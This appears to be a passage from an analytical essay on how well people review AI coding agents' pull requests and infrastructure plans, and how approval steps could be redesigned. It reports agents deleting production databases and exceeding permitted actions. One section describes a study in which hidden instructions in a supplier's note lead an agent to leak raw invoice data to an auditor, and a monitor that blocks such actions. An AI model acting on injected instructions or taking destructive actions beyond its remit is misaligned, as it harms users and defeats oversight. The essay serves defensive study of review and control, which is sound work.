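A high merge rate could mean that agents write good changes or that nobody is reading them. Let *b* be the share of pull requests that reviewers ought to refuse, and *r* the share of those that they do refuse. If they never refuse a sound one, the share refused is

*b* × *r*

Of the pull requests from undisclosed agents, 12.6% were not merged. Even if reviewers rejected all of these, the rate doesn't show how many bad changes they missed. Reviewers could have caught every bad change if 12.6% were bad, or only a quarter of them if half were bad.

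Few of the pull requests that closed without merging were clearly refused, though. Among undisclosed agents' closed pull requests, an estimated 2.8% had an explicit rejection by a maintainer, while 21.7% were replaced by a newer version and 54.0% closed without a stated reason. Maintainers refused between about one in 280 of all these agents' pull requests, if only the explicit rejections were refusals, and about one in 14, if every unexplained closure was also a refusal. These figures are rough, and the audit behind them contained only 19 explicit rejections across all kinds of author.

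Unmerged pull requests written by people are just as hard to interpret, because an estimated 28.7% of them were never meant to be merged. Some, for example, were experiments that someone opened to run the automatic checks.

Counting refusals also misses useful reviews that end in a merge. If a reviewer made the agent remove the encryption line and then merged the tag changes, the record would show another accepted pull request, even though the reviewer had prevented the loss of the orders.

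Some evidence supports the more flattering explanation. In 2,645 pairs of Terraform pull requests from the same repositories, agents introduced signs of wasteful or poorly organised configuration in 10.4% of cases and people in 10.3%. The most common sign was Terraform state with no shared storage, which is why Grigorev's state file was on his old laptop.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all from Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or less likely. Because all of these pull requests had been merged, the result could reflect the agents' skill, reviewers filtering out bad changes, or both. The filtering differed between agents, with 90% of OpenAI Codex's pull requests merged in those projects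 and 38% of Devin's.

### Pull requests with no recorded review

Comments are better evidence than merges that someone has read a pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of those that were reviewed, 59% had only AI reviewers, 31% had both AI and human reviewers, and 10% had only human reviewers. A person visibly took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

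The 61% is easy to misread as neglect of agents' work in particular. Duma and colleagues also looked at the repositories for which they had pull requests by both agents and people, and there the share without a review fell to 29%. In the remaining repositories it works out at about 74%. So a good deal depends on the project, and some projects may hardly review anything. The comparison within shared repositories is the more informative one:

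| In the same repositories | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| had a recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| had some recorded human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| had only human reviewers, as a share of those reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| human comments that gave instructions to an agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

Agents' pull requests were slightly more likely than people's to get a review and almost exactly as likely to have a person involved in it, but the kind of involvement differed. A quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions, such as asking the agent to fix a failing test. The rest included detailed criticism as well as a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, which could account for some of the differences.

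Someone may have read a change even if there is no record of it. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no comments, which could include one that an approver studied for 20 minutes, found nothing wrong with and approved. The opposite mistake is also possible, because an "lgtm" comment counts as human review even if its author didn't open the change.

The categories also don't show whether the person taking part was independent. In a pull request by an agent, the only human may be the developer who asked for the change and is now telling the agent how to finish it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) separates threads where the only person is the pull request's author from those with at least one other reviewer. A company that relies on separation of duties needs that distinction in its own records, and should also record who prompted the agent.

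### What reviewers say about the burden

Reviewers can describe things that don't appear in a public record, including which reviews they wish they had done better. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large, unnamed software company and then collected 2,590 survey responses there in July and August 2026. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the research as an intern there.

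Thirty-five percent of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. When asked what had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived, 47% said this happened more often and 19% less often. Keeping up with the volume was harder for 56% and easier for 22%, and 60% said they faced changes that were too large more often, compared with 13% who said less often. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review", and another said that lots of people simply rubber-stamp.

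Changes have also grown larger outside this company and Meta. Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that the median pull request grew by 64% in data from DX, which sells developer analytics.

Interviewees also said they used to decide how closely to read a change partly by who had written it, and an experienced colleague's work needed less scrutiny. The colleague's reputation is little help if they don't know how much of the change the colleague has read. Of the respondents, 49% said authors were now more often unable to explain a change, and 26% said less often. This is a serious problem for infrastructure changes, since a reviewer who doesn't know whether the orders database is live would naturally ask the author.

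The answers are encouraging in one respect. Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had moved toward higher-level questions such as design and intent, and 56% said they now put more effort into checking that a change solves the right problem. A useful question of this kind is why a pull request about tags also changes the database's encryption.

Respondents who had used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty with review volume than those who hadn't, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely to try it. Most users thought it improved the quality and speed of their reviews, but after relying on it, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

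Newman and colleagues also asked which measures, other than AI review, had helped. Respondents could pick two:

| Measure | Had used it or seen it used | Among their two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| authors explain the intent and decisions behind it | 36% | 26% |
| teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
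| management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| teams block changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% |

The survey collected opinions about what helped and did not measure effects. It had a 9% response rate, and only a few hundred people answered each question about how things had changed. Newman and colleagues drew the sample from people who had recently posted a comment on the company's development platform. People who approve everything without commenting were unlikely to be invited, so the survey may understate shallow review. On the other hand, people fed up with reviewing may have been keener to reply.

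### Longer reviews at firms that adopt agents

Two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, measured review in company data and found evidence against widespread rubber-stamping. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the November 2026 version of their working paper, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. The working paper uses differences in when firms adopted AI tools to estimate what changed after adoption.

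After a firm adopted coding agents, its pull requests increased by 35.7% and its lines of code by 44%. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, partly because pull requests waited longer for a reviewer. Active review also took 58.5% longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Pull request size explains little of this, because lines per pull request grew by only about 6% (1.44 / 1.357).

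Woodruff argued that most teams respond to a flood of AI code by rubber-stamping it. Two days later, after reading the paper, he withdrew the claim, and he now thinks the typical firm reviews the code more carefully. The figures support his new view, but not completely, because event logs don't record attention. "Active review" presumably runs from a reviewer's first action to the approval, and so includes hours when everyone was waiting for a reply or doing something else. Reviews may also take longer because the code was worse when submitted.

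The amount of code rose much more than the amount of finished work, and Woodruff treats this gap as evidence that reviewers are catching faults. Chen and Stratton found that finished tasks rose by only 13.7%, a result they call borderline. But the same gap would appear if developers split their tasks into more pull requests or wrote more code that nobody needed.

The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work, and firms that pay for such tracking may manage review more carefully than others. When Jellyfish wrote about an earlier version of the research, it said its own data showed pull requests moving through faster. The later finding of slower approval concerns coding agents specifically, while the earlier page was about AI coding tools in general, so approval may have slowed when agents arrived. Different methods could also explain the difference.

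### More discussion, but easier approval

Two further studies of pull requests seem to conflict. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Rahman and colleagues give the study's sample as 278,790 review conversations. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, they asked for changes less often, and they put 22% less effort into comments on particular lines.

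The extra rounds are consistent with Duma's finding that agents' work less often gets a purely human review. Rounds accumulate only once a review has started, and with an agent some of them are likely to be repeated instructions. Repeating a request for the same correction shows that the reviewer is engaged, but it doesn't mean they examined the change again each time.

The decline with experience can also fit Chen and Stratton's rise in comments, because one describes individuals over time and the other describes firms after adoption. Suppose comments per change jump by 38.6% when agents arrive, and each reviewer's commenting then falls by 22%. The result is

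1.386 × 0.78 ≈ 1.08

so reviewers would still comment about 8% more than before the agents came, while becoming steadily less careful. This combines figures from different samples and slightly different measures, so it only shows that both findings could be true. The reviewers at Newman's company could likewise be spending longer on each change and still feel that they had not been thorough enough.

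The rising approval rate in *Habituation at the Gate* could mean that reviewers became habituated to approving, or that they learned which tasks an agent does well or how to ask for them. The study rules out some innocent explanations. Approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with calendar time, so better models probably don't explain it. The typical pull request did not get smaller, and approval of people's work in the same repositories fell over the same period. Reviews also took 3.5 times as long to arrive, which suggests that the reviewers were increasingly busy. Habituation seems the more likely explanation, but the 400 reviewers averaged fewer than 29 reviews each, and the study measured approvals and comments rather than missed faults.

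The evidence conflicts on what happens after the merge. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, while Faros, which also sells engineering analytics, reported that quality fell as volume rose. Their customers may differ, or the two companies may measure quality differently. Bug reports, like DORA's failure rates, are a poor guide to rare deletions, and Chen and Stratton had no data on outages.

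## Whether a redesigned approval step brings reviewers' attention back

If reviewers check agents' work less closely as they get used to it, a company can change what the approval step shows them or asks them to do. No published trials seem to have tested such changes on infrastructure plans or deployment approvals. The nearest evidence comes from code review, hospital software, security warnings and two November 2026 studies of how people approve agents' work.

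Most of the proposed designs are meant to restore attention, but a reviewer can also miss an unwanted deletion because they don't know that anyone needs the resource. Let *u* be the share of unwanted deletions that a reviewer wouldn't recognise even with full attention, and *a* the share of the rest that they miss through inattention. The share they miss is

*u* + (1 − *u*) × *a*

Reviewers at the company in the earlier example miss three of the ten unwanted deletions each month. If *u* is 20%, they miss two of those three because they lack the knowledge to catch them, and would still miss them if a new design made every reviewer perfectly attentive.

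### Telling reviewers what to look for

One of the easiest changes to make had the largest effect. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, most of them software engineers, review 160 lines of Java code that registered users. The code wrote passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, a method with well-known weaknesses. One group got no special instructions. The researchers told the other three that they were interested in security problems, and also gave two of those groups a checklist.

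| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3% | 21% |
| look for security problems | 46% | 61% |
| the same, with a general checklist of 22 items | 46% | 57% |
| the same, with seven items chosen for this code | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.) The instruction raised the share of faults found from 12% to 54%, a large gain from a short instruction. Braz and colleagues say it made people eight times more likely to find a fault, but that figure is an odds ratio.

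Each participant did only one review, though. If "look for deletions" appeared above every plan, reviewers would probably stop noticing it within a week. A question that appears only when it applies, such as "This plan deletes a database. Does anyone need the data?", has a better chance of holding their attention.

The checklists brought no significant improvement, and other experiments give them only weak support. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) compared reviewing without guidance, with a checklist, and with a guided checklist that led people through the code step by step. The 67 developers, mostly inexperienced reviewers, found 7.0%, 9.7% and 7.3% of the defects respectively. The guided version took 82 minutes on average, against 51 without guidance. It did better on the smallest change (20.0% against 7.4%),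 but people found so few defects overall that we can conclude little from the experiment. According to Braz and colleagues, an earlier study with students, Akinola and Osofisan's *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), found no significant difference in efficiency.

A checklist for plans might work better if its items make the reviewer look something up. A reviewer can tick "deletion is safe" out of habit, but has to check before writing down when an application last connected to the database.

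### Asking for the expected effect first

The approval step could also hide the plan until the reviewer has written down what they expect it to do. For the encryption change, a reviewer might write "one database encrypted, tags added, nothing deleted", and the plan's "1 to destroy" would then contradict that expectation. Grigorev noticed his first mistake because the plan was far longer than he expected.

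*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept an AI's advice, can reduce over-reliance on it. An AI's advice is only loosely comparable to a Terraform plan, which Terraform calculates itself and the reviewer has little reason to doubt. The redesigned approval step is meant to expose any gap between what the plan does and what anyone wanted.

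If each written answer took a minute, 1,000 plans a month would add about 17 hours of work, and some reviewers would soon write "as described" every time. Asking how many deletions they expect makes a stock answer harder to give. A script can compare their number with the computed deletion list and hold the plan if they differ. It would take even less work to have the engineer who requests the change give that number once, along with the reason for the change.

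### Smaller plans and deletions at the top

Separating the encryption line from the tags gives the reviewer a plan that contains only the replacement. In code review, the benefit of splitting changes is less clear. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase et al., 2018) compared two groups of 14 people reviewing the same two changes to a small game. One group received the changes combined in one pull request, and the other received them as two. The combined pull request was only about 100 lines long and contained three planted faults. The combined group found 20 faults in total and the other group found 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combined group also raised six false alarms, while the other group raised one (p = 0.03). Review time was similar.

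This is a weak test of splitting a long plan, because both versions were already short. Fewer false alarms would still be useful, since colleagues will soon lose patience with a reviewer who keeps objecting to harmless changes.

Listing deletions and replacements first takes almost no effort once a script has found them. The best evidence for this ordering is the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, in which more people found a bug when its file came first. They recorded which files were on screen and didn't tell participants about the bugs beforehand, so the result comes from observed behaviour.

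Splitting a change into separate plans can also hide a danger. Suppose an agent turns off deletion protection for the orders database on Monday and proposes the encryption change on Wednesday. Both plans are short, and Monday's doesn't delete anything. A reviewer who sees only Wednesday's plan doesn't learn that the last safeguard against deleting the database is already off.

### Approving the consequence of a whole workflow

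*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), one of the November studies, deals with this kind of problem in simulated office tasks. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that covers only the last step gives no sign of trouble.

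The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which they should have refused.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
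| the same facts, arranged around their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The study measured people's decisions as well as their opinions. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. The benefit of arranging those facts around the consequence is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is a reduction in unsafe approvals of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens.

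Half the requests were bad, so participants also had good reason to be suspicious. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare, as they presumably are among infrastructure plans.

In a separate test, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 52 of 120 runs under attack when nothing was blocked automatically. When a monitor blocked any action it classified as forbidden or couldn't assess, the number fell to six, and the agent completed 100 harmless tasks instead of 104. Where a rule can identify a dangerous action, blocking it automatically seems more dependable than improving the approval screen.

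For Terraform, a consequence screen could list recent changes to the same resource above the plan, such as "Monday: deletion protection turned off. This plan: database deleted." A script could assemble this from past plans, so the reviewer would no longer have to remember the earlier change.

### Waypoint and the review of work plans

The other November study is about approving an agent's work plan, which happens earlier in the process. Approving a work plan guarantees less about what will change than approving a saved infrastructure plan, because the agent may then do something else.

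In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners who use coding agents. Six skimmed work plans, limited their reading time or simply approved them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. They often expected that they could undo the result or check the code later, which makes sense for a web page but not for the orders database. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

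In response, the researchers built Waypoint, a tool in which the agent has to list its assumptions and show what evidence it has for each. The agent also marks unusual decisions and sets out the tests its work must pass. Reviewers can comment on any item or reject it. Assumptions and decisions they leave alone count as accepted, because the researchers feared that requiring a series of confirmations would bring back rubber-stamping.

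For the encryption change, the list might include "AWS can encrypt this database in place", marked as unsupported. A reviewer who questioned that line could stop the mistake before Terraform computed anything.

Sixteen developers each used Waypoint for one task and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for another. Review and revision took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 without, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Developers made 83 separate requests or comments with Waypoint and 54 without. They asked for tests or other evidence 20 times with Waypoint and six times without. So the tool changed how they reviewed, at least for one session in an unfamiliar project.

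Fifteen of the 16 participants said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but their scores on a three-question quiz did not differ significantly. The quiz may have been too short to detect a real gain. Participants were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes (3.88 against 3.38 out of 5). A tool that raises confidence more than understanding could make automation bias worse.

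Felder and colleagues planted no flaws in the plans, so the trial can't show whether the extra ten minutes would help developers catch one. When agents later implemented the accepted plans, they followed 31 of 33 traceable requests that developers had added with Waypoint, but only 11 of 18 added in ordinary plan mode. Approving a work plan therefore doesn't replace reading the infrastructure plan that follows.

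### Typing the name, and whether friction becomes habit

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane suggested making a person type the name of anything an agent tries to delete. This resembles an attractor, the term *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) uses for a change to a dialog that draws attention to the most important information. Some of the attractors it tested were purely visual, while others briefly blocked the dangerous option.

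Requiring reviewers to type a resource's name helps only if the name distinguishes it from similar resources. `aws_db_instance.orders` may refer to a database in both staging and production, because both environments can be built from the same files. Typing `production/orders` would at least make the reviewer notice where the database is. The field also has to block pasting, or reviewers can copy the name without reading it.

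Reviewers may get used to typing names too. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval while the agent is running, and they argue that this turns users into "OK-button machines". They also note that each click on "always allow" widens the agent's permissions and that nothing narrows them again.

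Supporters of friction can reply that it should apply only to rare cases. If a company has 1,000 plans a month and five approvers, requiring a typed name on every plan means each approver types 200 a month. If 2% of plans delete or replace something that stores data, limiting the step to those plans reduces that to four a month, or about one a week. That seems infrequent enough for people to stop and think.

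However, making a confirmation rare may not be enough to get reviewers' attention. In an online experiment with security warnings, people who had become used to a frequent, unrelated notification paid less attention to a warning that appeared only once, and were less likely to obey it. The size of the effect depended on how similar the two looked. If the rare confirmation uses the same box and button as everyday approvals, reviewers may approve it out of habit the first time they see it. The confirmation for a deletion should therefore look and work differently from other approvals.

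Even then, most of the deletions that reviewers confirm will be legitimate, so they may learn that typing the name always turns out fine. *Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, describes a way to study this. The researchers had participants answer the same pop-up many times, then changed a text field in it to see who noticed. A company could do the same by asking its reviewers to confirm the deletion of a series of test databases and then a production one.

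### Test plans mixed in with real ones

Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell screeners afterwards whether they spotted them. A company could likewise put plans with a known unwanted deletion into its review queue. Reviewers would then see bad plans more often and get feedback, which real work seldom provides.

Suppose the company adds ten dangerous test plans a month to its 1,000 real ones. If one real plan in 5,000 would destroy a database, reviewers would see a dangerous plan about 50 times as often. That might still be too rare, since only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped in Wolfe's baggage task. A weekly practice session of ten plans, half of them bad, seems a better way to keep reviewers alert, although it could produce more false alarms.

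Scattered test plans are more useful for measurement. If reviewers missed 36 of 120 in a year, the company could estimate its miss rate for such plans at 30%, give or take eight percentage points. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take only 20 hours a year. No company seems to have published such an estimate, which is much better evidence than a record of 500 approvals.

The test plans have to look real, with a believable author and reason, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. The platform must never apply them, even if a reviewer approves them. The test plans measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to include.

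### When the reviewer doesn't know the system

Attention may not be enough, even when reviewers know what kind of problem to look for. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, 39% of reviewers given only an instruction to look for security problems still missed the use of MD5, and the reason they gave most often was a lack of knowledge or experience. Rahman and colleagues, in their study of file order, cite research in which a mismatch between the reviewer's expertise and the code made reviews slower and less effective. One practitioner in the Waypoint interviews described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

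Typing a name or watching for test plans doesn't give reviewers such facts, but the approval screen can show some of them. Hospitals have tried this with patient photographs, to stop doctors placing orders for the wrong person. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covered 2,558,746 orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when a photograph was displayed, with no extra work for staff. These errors occur in less than one order in 1,000, so the photographs seem to help even when people have little reason to expect a mistake.

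In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found that patient photographs at a children's hospital system were associated with 40% lower odds of staff withdrawing an order and entering it again, which they used as a sign of a wrong-patient order. Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019) studied a visual aid against duplicate orders in *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*. After its introduction, duplicate laboratory tests fell by 49% and duplicate scans by 40%, but duplicate medicine orders did not change significantly. Both studies are observational, so other differences could explain part of the results.

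The equivalent for a plan would be a few facts beside each deletion:

```text
DELETES DATA   aws_db_instance.orders
  environment      production
  last connection  4 seconds ago
  final snapshot   none
  request          "turn on encryption and keep the existing orders"
```

A reviewer who had never heard of the orders database could see from this screen that something was wrong. Someone has to connect the screen to AWS and keep the environment labels correct, because a production database labelled "staging" would be worse than one with no label. Bilal and colleagues propose a fuller package for network changes, including the conditions that must hold before the change, the staged rollout and the triggers for a rollback. They add that the package doesn't guarantee a good approval.

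Some facts aren't in any system, and for those the company needs another person. A second reviewer sounds like the natural answer to missed deletions. If each reviewer misses 30% independently, both miss only 9%, and the number that get through falls from three a month to 0.9. For the checks to be independent, the second reviewer must not see the first one's verdict. But if two of the three misses come from missing knowledge, and the second reviewer lacks the same knowledge, the share that both miss is

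0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 0.21

or about 2.1 a month. That is a poor return for twice the review time. Suppose instead that the plan goes to one person who works on the order system, knows which resources are live, and is no more attentive than anyone else. That person would miss about 1.25 a month, fewer than the two uninformed reviewers together, in half the time.
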